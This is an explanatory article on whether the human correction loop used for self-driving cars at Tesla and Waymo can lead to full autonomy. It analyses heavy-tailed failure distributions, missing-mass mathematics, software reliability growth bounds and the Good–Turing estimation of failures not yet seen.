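# Human-in-the-loop correction and whether it can lead to a system that needs no human

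## The correction loop and the argument that it ends in full autonomy

Human-in-the-loop correction is a way of improving an automated system while it is in use. In a cycle called the correction loop, people watch the system, step in when it fails, and use the failure to change it so that the next version fails less often. Developers of many AI systems rely on some form of this loop, and self-driving cars offer an unusually long public record of it. Waymo, the Alphabet company that began as Google's self-driving car project in 2009, and the carmaker Tesla have both run such loops for over a decade, and both have said publicly, sometimes with dates, where they expect the loop to lead. The hope is that the system will eventually need no human correction. One reason to doubt this is that situations nobody has seen before keep arising on the road, and someone has to be there to handle them.

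### One turn of the loop

Philip Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, contrasts two street scenes in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026). In one, a pedestrian rests a hand on the pole of an ordinary stop sign. The car should stop, let the person cross, and then go. In the other, a construction worker holds a stop sign on a loose pole. The car should stop and wait until the worker flips the sign to "slow".

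Suppose a test car mistakes the worker for the pedestrian and starts to pull away. The safety driver, an employee behind the wheel, brakes. Engineers later replay the recording and find that the car recognized both the sign and the person, but that its training data included almost no signs on hand-held poles. They collect or simulate more such scenes, mark the right behavior in each, and retrain the software. Then they run the new version through the original scene and many older ones to check that nothing else got worse. If it passes, they send it to the whole fleet.

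Tesla built its early loop around its customers. *How Tesla is ushering in the age of the learning car* (Fehrenbacher, 2015) describes how the cars sent data from drives with automatic steering to Tesla, which trained its algorithms on the data, tested them and put them into upcoming software. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said each driver became an "expert trainer" for the system.

Waymo has since automated much of the work of spotting poor driving. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a cycle in which a program called the Critic flags poor driving in the records of driverless trips. Waymo then generates better alternatives to what the car did, trains on them, tests the result in a simulator, and has the Critic check the fix. It puts the new version on the road only after its safety process finds no unreasonable risk. People still handle the hardest cases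 and take part in the decision to release, but the human work in the loop can shrink whether or not the driving improves.

A *failure type* is a class of situations that the system gets wrong for the same reason, so that one fix could cover them all. The hand-held stop sign is one example. The *residual failure rate* is how often the system still fails after the fixes made so far. If a repair reduces a printer's jams from one in 50 pages to one in 2,000, its residual failure rate is one in 2,000. Failure types have a *heavy tail* when there are so many rare ones that together they account for much of the risk. Similarly, a few hundred words make up most of a newspaper, yet a learner who knows them all still meets an unfamiliar word on nearly every page. The *operating domain* is the set of places, weather, speeds and other conditions in which a system is allowed to work, just as some new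 drivers are allowed to drive only by day.

SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from 0 to 5, and the dispute is mostly about levels 2 to 4. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while a human driver watches the road the whole time. At level 3, the car drives itself under certain conditions, and the human may look away but must take over when the car signals. At level 4, the car does all the driving within its operating domain and must bring itself to safety if something goes wrong. *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* (Lambert, 2026) contrasts Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) as customers use it, which leaves the driver legally responsible, with Waymo's cars, which carry passengers with no human backup on board.

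### Six premises

It takes six premises to get from a working correction loop to a system that needs no human.

1. Failures come from a fixed distribution. Next year's roads produce the same failure types, with the same probabilities, as this year's.
2. The loop notices the failures, including those that happen to do no harm.
3. Developers fix each noticed failure for good, and the fix creates no others.
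4. The failures still unseen shrink fast enough. Their total probability, known as the *missing mass*, becomes small within a number of miles that a real fleet can drive.
5. Some residual failure rate is low enough to withdraw the supervisor, and developers can show that the system has reached it.
6. No other human work is then left.

Premises 1 to 3 already imply that the failure rate tends to zero. If the probabilities don't change, every failure type that can occur will eventually occur, and the loop then removes it. That could take a trillion miles, so the argument needs premise 4. Premise 5 combines a judgment about acceptable risk with a measurement problem, since a fleet might be safe enough long before anyone could prove it. Premise 6 does not follow from the other five, because a car that never crashed would still need someone to free it when it got stuck.

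"Converge" can therefore mean three things. The residual failure rate can tend to zero, falling below any positive threshold if the fleet drives far enough. The rate can fall below a set tolerance, such as the crash rate of human drivers, and stay there. Or the amount of human work can tend to zero, either per task or in total.

A system can converge in one of these senses but not in another. A car that always crashes once every 50 million miles never approaches a crash rate of zero, but its rate could be well below a set tolerance. Human work per mile can also fall while total human work rises. A fleet that drives a million miles a year and needs one hour of human help per thousand miles needs 1,000 hours of help a year. If the help needed per mile falls to a tenth and the fleet drives a hundred times as far, it needs 10,000 hours a year.

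Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, described progress as a "march of nines" in an interview with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. A nine is a tenfold cut in the failure rate, such as from 99% to 99.9% reliability, and he said every nine takes the same amount of work. He guessed that Tesla got through two or three in his five years there. If he is right, reaching any failure rate above zero takes a finite amount of work, but reaching exactly zero takes an infinite amount. Karpathy was also skeptical that driverless cars had eliminated human work. He noted that people assist them from remote centers, so "we haven't actually removed the person".

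### What the developers predicted

Musk summarized the optimistic case in 2015 when he said, in remarks reported by Fehrenbacher, "When one car learns something, they all learn it." A year later, in *Master Plan, Part Deux* (2016), he promised a self-driving capability "10X safer than manual via massive fleet learning". He expected worldwide regulatory approval to take about 6 billion miles of driving. The fleet was then learning from just over 3 million miles a day, so reaching 6 billion at that pace would have taken about five and a half years.

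In April 2019, Musk expected the system to be "feature complete" that year and thought that by about the second quarter of 2020 Tesla would be confident enough to say that people need not touch the wheel (CleanTechnica, *Tesla Autonomy Day Video & Dozens Of Quotes*, 2019). He also said, "We will have more than one million robotaxis on the road," meaning within a year (The Truth About Cars, *Horses and Guinea Pigs*, 2019). Fortune (2025) later called the pledge "a future that never came".

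In January 2026, after Tesla had missed another deadline at the end of 2025, Musk wrote that safe unsupervised driving needed roughly 10 billion miles of training data. CleanTechnica's *Does Tesla Need Another Year of Self-Driving Training?* (2026) quotes his reason: "Reality has a super long tail of complexity." Electrek called this a moved goalpost, because Musk had spoken of 6 billion miles in 2016. That is a little unfair, since the earlier figure was a guess about what regulators would want. By May 2026 the fleet had logged 10.03 billion miles and was adding about 29 million a day, Carscoops reported, but owners still had no version that they could leave unsupervised.

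Tesla has since put driverless cars on the road, though within narrow limits. In August, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported that the company's taxis in that city seemed to be running without supervisors. In October, Tesla named the second quarter of 2027 as the date for unsupervised driving in customers' own cars. According to *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* (Lambert, 2026), owners would be adding their cars to Tesla's managed taxi fleet, and the cars would drive unsupervised only where that fleet already operates. Lambert put the fleet's total at nearly 2 million unsupervised miles. By December it was 10 million, in eight cities in Texas and Florida, according to Tesla figures in *特斯拉股东大会* (新浪汽车, 2026), a Chinese account of the company's shareholder meeting. That is a steep rise for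 six weeks, so the two totals may not count the same thing.

At that meeting, on December 3, Musk said he was 99% confident that unsupervised driving would work "everywhere on Earth next year" (Ehsan, 2026, *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere*). He added that availability would depend on regulators. *Tesla sollen laut Musk 2027 weltweit autonom fahren können* (trend.at, 2026) reports both this qualification and his history of missed predictions.

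Waymo's early forecast also went wrong. In March 2018 the company announced up to 20,000 electric Jaguars, enough for about a million trips on a typical day (Waymo, 2018). The cars were to start joining the driverless fleet in 2020, and all 20,000 were to arrive within the service's first two years (Fortune, 2018). In January 2020 Waymo had roughly 100 minivans in Phoenix and 1,500 monthly users (Leaf, 2020). The service later grew, reaching 14 cities in September 2026 (Compton, 2026). That month it gave about 51,000 driverless rides a day in California, according to state data (Hubbard, 2026). This is about a twentieth of the daily trips forecast in 2018, though California is only one of the eight states where Waymo operates.

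These misses count against the developers' timing more than against convergence itself. Waymo's forecast was about fleet size, which depends on money and permits as well as failure rates. Musk's mileage thresholds are more relevant because each is in effect a guess at premise 4, and the guess of 10 billion miles has already failed for customers' cars. Mileage is a weak basis for such a guess, since ten billion miles on familiar commutes may reveal fewer new failure types than far fewer miles in unfamiliar places. Yet both companies now run cars with nobody at the wheel, which most forecasters of permanent supervision would not have conceded in advance. The developers have judged the residual failure rate low enough to remove the driver within a restricted operating domain.

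Waymo's current statements are more careful than Musk's. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the company credits its automated loop with letting a level 4 system "systematically address the long tail of driving scenarios". It also concedes that it is "impossible to find every edge case on the road", and presents simulation as a way to encounter some of the rarest ones early. So Waymo is claiming a tolerable failure rate without promising zero failures. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, told Axios that there is no "one silver bullet" for reaching safe autonomy (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026).

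Waymo also disputes Tesla's route. It calls trying to improve a level 2 system into full autonomy a "false summit", arguing that driving with no human in the car reveals new situations that human supervisors "might unconsciously smooth over". Waymo has a commercial interest in saying so, but the mechanism is plausible and bears on premise 2. A driver who brakes early out of habit prevents a failure but also hides it, so the correction loop can't learn from it and the supervised record makes the system look better than it is.

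### Koopman's objection

Koopman has doubted the argument for years. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, a post introducing his 2018 position paper, he warned that a heavy tail of surprises could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety through a "simplistic drive/fail/fix" process. He is blunter in his 2026 essay, where he writes, "I think we will likely not solve the heavy-tail training problem," at least "in the foreseeable future".

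He defines an edge case as anything that the training data leaves out or under-represents, however common it is in the world. Examples include a heavy parka in summer, or a construction vest if the developers collected their data away from construction zones. Many edge cases are new combinations of ordinary things, like the worker, the pole and the stop sign, and the number of combinations is practically infinite. This is his argument against premise 4. He objects to premise 1 because the world is always changing, and to premise 3 because retraining on a known edge case sometimes fails to fix it. He speculates that end-to-end machine learning, in which one network turns sensor data into driving commands, makes unwanted behavior harder to remove.

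Koopman asks whether developers can catch enough edge cases for people to accept the remaining risk. His answer is "Perhaps", though he estimates that this is "easily a decade away. If it can be done at all." He regards today's robotaxi services as hybrids of computer and human, in which remote assistants supply the judgment that the software lacks, and he does not object to companies running them this way in the meantime if they do it safely.

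Koopman's position is closer to Waymo's than the tone of either suggests. Both say that no one can find all the edge cases in advance. Waymo holds that simulation, automated criticism and driverless experience can make the remainder small enough to manage as the service grows. Koopman expects growth to cause problems, because more cars driving more miles in more cities will run into more edge cases. The two expectations are compatible if the failure rate per mile falls more slowly than the mileage rises, since the cars would then become safer per mile while the total number of failures rose each year.

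## How fast the remaining failures shrink as observed ones are fixed

Premise 4 is about speed, and it is easiest to study by assuming that premises 1 to 3 hold without exception, so that the roads never change, the loop detects every failure, and every fix works permanently. (Real fixes sometimes fail, which a later section covers.) The only failures left are then of types the fleet has never encountered. How quickly these decline depends on how the probability is spread over the failure types, and the driving required ranges from a few million miles to more than any fleet could do.

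### The expected missing mass

The failure rate is easier to analyze per encounter than per mile. An encounter is any situation that the original, unrepaired system would get wrong. Each encounter is an independent draw from a list of failure types, in which type i has probability pᵢ and the probabilities add up to 1. The system fails the first time it meets a type, and engineers then fix the problem so that the system handles that type from then on. The chance that the next encounter is of an unseen type, and so causes a failure, is called the missing mass. If a car has one encounter every 1,000 miles and the missing mass is 1%, the car fails about once every 100,000 miles.

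The chance that a single encounter is not of type i is 1 − pᵢ, so the chance that n encounters in a row all miss it is (1 − pᵢ)^n. Koopman compares collecting driving data to studying a million Powerball tickets. About one ticket in 292 million wins the grand prize, so the chance that a million tickets include no grand prize is 99.7%. A failure type that is still unseen adds pᵢ to the missing mass, and a type already seen adds nothing, so type i contributes pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^n on average. Adding up over all the types gives:

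expected missing mass after n encounters = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^n

This sum tends to zero for every list of probabilities, including infinite lists. Take the most common types that together account for 99.9% of the probability. There are finitely many of them, so a fleet that drives for long enough will meet them all, and the remaining types can then add at most 0.1% to the sum. The same argument works for any percentage below 100. So under premises 1 to 3, the loop can become very slow, but it never stops permanently while failures remain.

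### Three ways to spread the probability

Suppose first that there are N types, all equally likely. The sum becomes (1 − 1/N)^n, which is very nearly e^(−n/N). Each further nine takes about 2.3 × N encounters, however many nines the developers already have. With 1,000 types, 2,300 encounters cut the failures tenfold, and another 2,300 cut them tenfold again.

Now suppose the probabilities fall geometrically, with each type, say, half as likely as the one before. After n encounters, the fleet has almost certainly met every type much more likely than 1/n and hardly any that are much less likely. The most likely unseen type therefore has a probability of around 1/n. The types after it add half as much, a quarter as much and so on, so the total probability of the unseen types is also of the order of 1/n (about 1.44/n for halving). Each additional nine of reliability therefore requires a tenfold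 increase in the fleet's total data.

In a power law, pᵢ is proportional to 1/i^β. With a tail exponent β of 2, the tenth most common type is a hundredth as likely as the most common one. With β at 1.25, it is about an eighteenth as likely. As before, the fleet has met most of the types more likely than 1/n, and there are roughly n^(1/β) of these. The total probability of all types after the k-th is proportional to 1/k^(β−1), so setting k = n^(1/β) gives a missing mass proportional to n^−(1−1/β). At β = 2, the missing mass falls like 1/n^(1/2), and each additional nine takes 100 times the data. At β = 1.25, it falls like 1/n^(1/5), and each additional nine takes 100,000 times the data. The missing mass shrinks this slowly because the rare types together are far more likely than the most likely one among them.

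The table gives the approximate number of encounters needed to bring the expected missing mass down to each level.

| Spread of the failure types | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | Data for the next nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 equally likely types | 2,300 | 4,600 | 6,900 | 9,200 | 2,300 more |
| Each type half as likely as the last | 14 | 140 | 1,400 | 14,000 | 10 times as much |
| Power law, β = 2 | 48 | 4,800 | 480,000 | 48 million | 100 times as much |
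| Power law, β = 1.25 | 150,000 | 15 billion | 1,500 trillion | 150 million trillion | 100,000 times as much |

Early progress is a poor guide to later progress. With β at 2, a fleet reduces its remaining failures to 10% after 48 encounters, far sooner than a fleet facing 1,000 equally likely failure types. But it needs about 5,000 times as many encounters as that fleet to reach 0.01%.

The same goes for mileage targets such as Musk's 10 billion miles. Suppose, for illustration, that an unrepaired car has one encounter every 1,000 miles, or 10 million in 10 billion miles. If each type is half as likely as the last, the repaired cars fail about once in 7 billion miles. With a power law, they fail once in 4.6 million miles at β = 2 and once in 23,000 miles at β = 1.25. The first rate would satisfy almost anyone, but the last would be disastrous for a driverless car.

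### New failure types without end

While the missing mass shrinks, the list of known failure types keeps growing. A type is on the list after n encounters with probability 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^n, and the sum of these probabilities over all types is the expected number of distinct types found. Under a power law this number grows in proportion to n^(1/β), with no upper limit. Ben-Hamou, Boucheron and Ohannessian (2017), in *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts*, credit the result to the mathematician Samuel Karlin and state that the actual count, not only its average, follows this curve as n grows.

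With β at 2, a fleet has found about 140 types of failure after 10,000 encounters and about 1,380 after a million. Between those two points, engineers have had to deal with more than 1,200 new types, while the missing mass has fallen from 0.7% to 0.07%.

If a developer's failure rate falls as a power law predicts, novel failures will keep appearing, so a steady supply of them is weak evidence that the correction loop has stopped working. Koopman calls edge cases "a problem that is never going away", and under a power law he is right even if the cars become ten times safer every few years. News reports of strange robotaxi incidents are hard to interpret for the same reason.

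### Hutter's memorizing learner

The formula for the missing mass also appears in machine learning theory. In *Learning Curve Theory*, Hutter (2021) wanted to explain why the error of large neural networks falls as a power of the amount of training data. The measured powers were well below 1/2, whereas a model with a fixed, finite number of parameters would normally give 1/2 or 1. The simplest learner he could think of that behaves this way stores every labeled example it sees, answers correctly when the same item comes up again, and errs on anything new. Its expected error is exactly Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^n, so it is equivalent to a correction loop with perfect fixes.

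Hutter gets the same three curves. He writes the power law with α + 1 where this account has β, and his error falls like n^(−α/(1+α)), which is n^(−(1−1/β)). In his model, an error that falls with a power below 1/2 implies a β below 2. If failure types on the road were spread like the data in those neural network experiments, each nine would take more than 100 times the data. The analogy is weak, because the error of a network on text or images is not a crash rate, and Hutter qualifies one of his own inferences with "assuming this toy model has any real-world relevance".

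He also proves that if infinitely many types have a probability above zero, the expected error keeps rising back to the order of 1/n, however steeply those probabilities fall and whether or not they follow a power law. Each additional nine of reliability can therefore take the same amount of additional data in the long run only if the number of failure types is finite.

The model's biggest weakness as a description of a self-driving car is that its learner never generalizes. Seeing one hand-held stop sign teaches it nothing about the next type on the list. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) restates Hutter's result and then considers data generated by layers of hidden rules. The learning curve for such data can be S-shaped, with error staying high until the learner has enough data to detect the rules and then dropping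 quickly because one rule covers many items. In the terms used here, a system that generalizes well has fewer and larger failure types. A later section considers whether driving systems learn this way.

### Koopman's ceiling

The best-known argument for doubting that repairs help enough comes from a slide in *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018). Koopman asked his audience at a NASA workshop to imagine a car that meets an unsafe "surprise" every million miles, and a test program of a billion miles. He then gave two scenarios that fit this description.

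In one scenario, there are 100 kinds of surprise, and each occurs once in 100 million miles. The test cars meet each kind about ten times. The chance of missing any given kind is e^−10, or about 1 in 22,000, so the engineers will almost certainly see all 100. According to the slide, they fix every bug "with luck."

In the other world there are 100,000 kinds of surprise, and each occurs once in 100 billion miles. A billion miles of driving again produces about 1,000 surprises, but nearly all are of different kinds. The engineers fix about 995 kinds, leaving about 99,005. The rate of surprises falls by 1%, so the car goes 1.01 million miles between surprises instead of a million. Koopman concludes that the bug fixes bring "no real improvement" and calls the result the "heavy tail testing ceiling".

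The arithmetic is correct, and it is alarming because both cars start out failing once every million miles, so the developers can't tell from that rate which case they are in. The cars differ in how often the same failures recur, and the next section uses this difference to make an estimate.

"Ceiling" is too strong a word, though, because failures fall exponentially in both worlds. All kinds are equally likely within each world, so each tenfold drop in failures takes a fixed distance: 230 million miles with 100 kinds and 230 billion with 100,000. A billion-mile test is too short to show the second curve falling. The Tesla fleet, at 29 million miles a day, would take about 22 years to drive 230 billion miles, and a fleet several times larger could do it within a decade. Koopman was also describing a possibility. He had no measurement of how many kinds there are, and he put a question mark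 after "Heavy Tail Distribution" in the title of his next slide.

Real lists of failures are probably a mixture of the two worlds. Hutter points out that when some groups of types are much more common than others, the error falls in phases, fast at first and then at a slower rate set by the rarer groups. Suppose 100 common types share 99% of the probability and 100,000 rare ones share the last 1%. The missing mass falls to 10% after about 240 encounters and is almost exactly 1% after 1,000. It then falls so slowly that reaching 0.1% takes about 23 million encounters.

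A flat stretch in the failure rate shows that the remaining failure types are rare compared with the data so far, but they may still appear later. After 10,000 encounters, a developer would see a flat rate and might well conclude, mistakenly, that the method had hit its limit. Extrapolating from the first 500 encounters would have led to the opposite mistake of expecting many more nines of reliability within the year.

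### When repairs really do achieve nothing

The LessWrong post *What's hard about long tails* makes the stronger claim that "long tails cannot be handled by iterative improvement". Its example is a fire insurance company whose monthly claims follow a power law in size. If the chance of a claim of size x is proportional to 1/x^k, with k between 1 and 2, the average claim is infinite even though every claim is finite. The company prevents the fires that happen once a year, then those that happen once a decade, until it has prevented 95% of all fires. Its expected loss is still infinite, because the huge fires that make it infinite have not happened yet.

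That argument is valid for a heavy tail of severity, but it doesn't apply to a heavy tail of failure types. If the harm from any single failure has a maximum, then the expected harm per encounter is at most that maximum multiplied by the missing mass, and the missing mass tends to zero. The harm from one car's worst crash, for example, is finite. In the comments, the author accepts that "magnitude of events is bounded" in most real cases and attributes the trouble to the number of unrelated rare events. But the calculation relies on an infinite loss, so it doesn't support the conclusion when harm is bounded.

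One commenter more usefully observed that a product becomes worth having when its failure rate drops below some threshold, which is often much lower than people expect and takes more effort to reach than they plan for. Whether fixing problems one at a time can reach that threshold depends on the field. The author can still make the weaker but serious claim that in some fields the threshold is so low, and the tail of rare failures so heavy, that repairs won't reach it in any reasonable time. Premise 4 would fail in such a field even though the failure rate tends to zero.

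The author also doubted that anyone builds highly reliable software by starting with buggy programs and fixing what comes up. The commenter replied that the big technology companies do just that. The author agreed, but added that their products are full of bugs and would have ruined the companies if even one bug in a hundred had killed somebody.

### A bound for any finite list of faults

Developers rarely know β, which they need to make predictions from a power law. Bishop and Bloomfield (1996) proved a bound that doesn't require it in *A conservative theory for long-term reliability-growth prediction*. If a program starts with N faults and every fault that shows itself is fixed, its expected failure rate after t hours of use is at most N/(e·t), where e is about 2.718. Calculating this bound doesn't require knowing how rare the individual faults are.

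*Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 2002) gives the full proof, which takes a few lines. After n encounters, miles or hours, a fault that causes a failure with probability p per unit contributes p(1 − p)^n to the expected failure rate, which is no more than p·e^(−np). Frequent faults contribute little because the engineers have almost certainly found them, and very rare faults contribute little because they hardly ever occur. Setting the derivative of p·e^(−np) to zero shows that it peaks at p = 1/n, where it equals 1/(e·n). Each fault contributes at most this much, so N faults contribute at most N/(e·n).

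The assumptions are nearly the same as premises 1 to 3. Each fault causes failures at a constant rate and is fixed as soon as it causes one, and fixing it doesn't change the others. If it takes d failures on average before a fix succeeds, the bound becomes N·d/(e·n), so if only one fix in five works, the bound is five times larger.

In Koopman's world with 100,000 kinds of surprise, the bound guarantees no more than one surprise every 27,000 miles after a billion miles of testing, while the true rate is one every 1.01 million miles. The bound is so pessimistic here because it assumes that each kind of surprise occurs at the worst possible rate, once in a billion miles, when each is actually a hundred times rarer. Relying on the bound can also require a lot of testing. Bishop and Bloomfield calculate that a target of one failure in a billion hours could take up to a billion × N/e hours of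 prior use, where N is the number of faults, or 3.7 billion hours for ten faults.

Still, with a finite list of failure types, ten times the data always lowers the bound on the failure rate tenfold, whereas an infinite power law may require 100 or 100,000 times the data for each additional nine of reliability. A finite list can look like a power law for a long time, but the fleet eventually encounters every type on it. If a power law with β = 2 stopped after 10,000 types, the rarest type would occur about once in 160 million encounters. After several times that many encounters, the fleet's failure rate would fall exponentially.

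The bound's usefulness therefore depends on whether N is finite and roughly how large it is. For a conventional program, the number of faults can't be much larger than the number of lines of code. For a car in traffic, N depends on how many different situations can arise and how many of them one fix can cover. Koopman holds that N is practically infinite in this case, which would make the bound no help.

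### What happens to software that people keep debugging

Software companies ran correction loops long before carmakers did, and some measured the results. In a 1984 paper, Edward Adams of IBM used the bug history of the company's mainframe software to estimate how often each fault would cause trouble for a single user. In a typical product, about a third of the faults would each affect a given installation only about once in 5,000 years. Most of the benefit of fixing faults came from a small number of frequent ones, which users mostly found early in a product's life. Adams concluded that after that, a typical user would do better to install most fixes only when the faults caused trouble.

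A fault that occurs once in 5,000 years on one machine would occur about once every five years across a thousand machines running the same software, and a product can contain hundreds of such faults. Rare faults add up in the same way across a fleet of cars, but restarting a car can't undo the harm if it has hit someone.

Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999), in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, tried to explain how large systems improve as people debug them. The chance that any one bug survives t tests falls exponentially with t, but Adams's data and other studies showed that the failure rate of a whole large system falls only in proportion to 1/t. A big operating system therefore improves far more slowly than a system with a few bugs of similar frequency, which behaves like Koopman's world with 100 kinds of surprise.

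Their explanation is that bugs differ enormously in how often they cause failures. Exponential curves with different speeds add up to k/t if each tenfold band of frequency contains about the same number of bugs, for instance if as many bugs cause a failure once in 1,000 to 10,000 tests as once in 10,000 to 100,000. This is the geometric case again, in which rare types don't outnumber common ones but are spread over many bands. A tester who clears one band cuts the failure rate tenfold and then has to run ten times as many tests to clear the next.

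The result implies a rule of thumb that engineers of safety-critical systems already knew, that getting a program to run for 10,000 hours between failures takes at least 10,000 hours of testing. Brady and colleagues argue that this is about the best one can hope for, and that the result is usually worse. They presented their work in May 1996, some months before Bishop and Bloomfield's paper came out, and acknowledge that the two overlap. Both give an upper limit of the form k/t, but Brady and colleagues also argue that big systems stay close to that limit over a wide range of t. This claim is less secure than the limit itself, because it depends on the bugs being spread over many bands. With N equally common bugs, the failure rate would soon drop far below the limit.

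The IBM data are encouraging because the tail gets lighter among the rarer bugs. Brady and colleagues report that the number of bugs per unit of frequency ε follows roughly ε^−1.5 among the more frequent bugs and bends to ε^−1 among the rarer ones. In the terms used here, ε^−1.5 is a power law with β = 2, and ε^−1 is the geometric case. A developer fixing those bugs would have needed about 100 times as much testing for each additional nine of reliability at first, and only ten times as much later.

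Bishop and Bloomfield (2003), in *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, discuss the log-normal distribution, which would produce this bend. In a log-normal distribution, the logarithms of the fault rates follow a bell curve. Mullen had found that it fitted Adams's data better than the power law Adams had used. A log-normal might be expected because a program must pass through a series of branches to reach a given line of code, each taken with some probability, and multiplying many such probabilities tends to give a log-normal. Bishop and Bloomfield checked this on a program of more than 10,000 lines written for the European Space Agency. The frequency with which its blocks of code ran was close to log-normal, though the fit was poorer at the extremes.

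On the high side of the bell curve, each band of frequency contains more faults than the one above it. Near the peak the numbers level off, which gives k/t, and beyond the peak they decline. So if fault rates are log-normal, each additional nine of reliability will eventually take less work than the last. But getting past the peak can take a huge amount of use, because the spread is wide. For the IBM and Stratus operating systems that Mullen studied, one standard deviation is a factor of 13 to 33 in the fault rate. The prediction also depends on the far side of the curve, which is partly an extrapolation because nobody could count the faults that had never caused a failure.

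Based on these records, a permanent stall seems unlikely for ordinary software, and each additional nine of reliability takes around ten times as much testing. Progress may be harder for self-driving cars. The spread of fault rates in a program comes from its branching structure, and its length limits the total number of faults. A neural network that drives has no comparable list of faults, and its undiscovered failures depend on what can happen in a street. The tenfold increase in testing is therefore better treated as a favorable case for driving than as a forecast.

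### The march of nines

Karpathy's claim that every nine takes the same amount of work describes the shape of this curve. In the interview with Patel, he said that a demo that works 90% of the time has reached only the first nine. He recalled a flawless ride in an early Waymo car around 2014, which made him think the technology was close. But a car that has reached only the first nine would give nine out of ten visitors a flawless ride, so one such ride is almost no evidence of how many nines remain.

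Whether the claim is true depends on what counts as work. If work means miles of data, the claim holds only when the failure types are finite in number and roughly equally likely. In every other case considered here, each nine takes at least ten times as much data as the one before.

The claim can fit a power law if work means a team's effort over a year, and if the data grows exponentially while that effort stays the same. If a fleet's total mileage doubles every year without extra work by the engineers, a nine takes about 3.3 years in the geometric case, 6.6 years with β = 2, and nearly 17 years with β = 1.25. The number of miles needed for each nine grows exponentially, but the time per nine is constant, so progress would feel steady to the engineers. Karpathy may have had something like this in mind, since he was describing years of effort at a company whose fleet kept growing.

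Each additional nine takes longer to reach once the fleet's mileage stops growing exponentially, as it must when most of the cars that could join the fleet have joined. If β is 2, the next nine requires going from 10 billion miles to a trillion, which would take Tesla's fleet over 90 years at a constant 29 million miles a day.

Even if collecting the data took no effort, someone or something would still have to fix each new failure type, and the number of fixes per nine also depends on the tail. If each type is half as likely as the last, a nine takes three or four more fixes, and Karpathy's claim holds almost exactly. With β at 2, each nine takes ten times as many fixes as the one before, and with β at 1.25 it takes 10,000 times as many. A team of constant size could keep pace only if the work per fix fell at the same rate, through automation like Waymo's Critic, or if each fix covered more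 and more situations.

Karpathy's guess of two or three nines in five years at Tesla can be roughly checked against the fleet's mileage. Five years at 29 million miles a day, a rate the fleet reached only later, come to 53 billion miles, about 50 times what the fleet would have covered in one year at the pace Musk gave in 2016. Fifty times the data yields 1.7 nines in the geometric case, 0.85 of a nine with β = 2, and a third of a nine with β = 1.25. Karpathy's guess exceeds all three, even with a generous estimate of the mileage.

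The early nines may have come quickly because a few common failure types caused most of the trouble, as in the mixture of common and rare types. Much of the progress may also have come from better networks and training methods, which can remove many failure types at once without the fleet having encountered each one. Karpathy's recollection is too vague to show which explanation is right. If the early failures were the easy ones, progress will slow down, but a developer that keeps finding better networks and training methods could keep up the pace for a long time, even when the remaining failures are rare.

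## Estimating the failures that have not been seen yet

In Koopman's scenario with 100 kinds of surprise, the first 40 surprises should include about eight pairs of the same kind, while in the scenario with 100,000 kinds they would almost certainly include none. A developer who compared the failures with one another could therefore tell the two scenarios apart after about 40 million miles, long before a billion-mile test ended. The Good–Turing estimator uses such repeats to estimate the missing mass without needing the tail exponent β or the number of failure types.

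### Turing's codebook problem

Alan Turing devised the estimator in 1940 or 1941 while working on the German navy's Enigma cipher. McAllester and Schapire describe the problem he faced in *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators*. Part of the Enigma key was a three-letter sequence, which the operator picked from a book listing them all in random order. Operators picked some sequences more often than others, because a book tends to fall open where its binding is creased and the entry at the top of such a page was likely to come up again. Turing wanted to use a sample of earlier choices to estimate the probability that the current one was a repeat.

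I. J. Good recalled in *A. M. Turing's statistical work in World War II* (1979) that he was Turing's main statistical assistant in 1941. He published the method, with Turing's permission, in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters* (1953). That paper gives Turing much of the credit. It is written in terms of animal species and lists vocabulary, chess openings and accident proneness as other uses. Good did not reveal his wartime job until 1976, according to *The Secret Life of I. J. Good* (Zabell, 2023).

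Under the rule, the chance that the next animal belongs to a new species is approximately the number of species that appear exactly once in the sample, divided by the sample size.

The derivation takes a few lines. Type i appears exactly once in n encounters with probability n·pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^(n−1), because any of the n encounters can be the one that shows it and the other n − 1 must all miss it. Adding this up over all the types and dividing by n gives:

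expected share of encounters whose type appears once = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^(n−1)

The right-hand side is the expected missing mass after n − 1 encounters, so the estimate is slightly too high on average, by at most 1/n.

The rule also has an intuitive explanation. If an event's type appears nowhere else in the log, that event would have surprised someone who had seen only the other events. Checking every event this way gives the share of surprises, which is the share of events whose type appears once.

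### A log of 200 events

Suppose a fleet drives 4 million miles on one software version and logs 200 events in which the car made a mistake. Engineers sort these events into 115 failure types.

| Times the type appears | Number of types | Number of events |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 80 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 |
| 3 | 10 | 30 |
| 10 | 5 | 50 |

Eighty of the 200 events are of a type that appears only once, so the chance that the next event is of a new type is about 40%. The fleet has one event per 20,000 miles, so it should encounter a new type about every 50,000 miles. If the next release permanently fixes all 115 types seen so far, the failure rate should fall by only 60%, from once in 20,000 miles to once in 50,000.

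McAllester and Schapire proved a limit on how far the estimate can fall short, whatever the distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ:

missing mass ≤ estimate + (2√2 + √3) × √(ln(3/δ)/n)

For 200 events and 95% confidence, the added term is 65 percentage points, which puts the limit at 105%. This limit is uninformative because no probability exceeds 100%. Reducing the added term to 10 points would take about 8,500 events, or 170 million miles at this fleet's rate. Reducing it to one point would take 17 billion miles.

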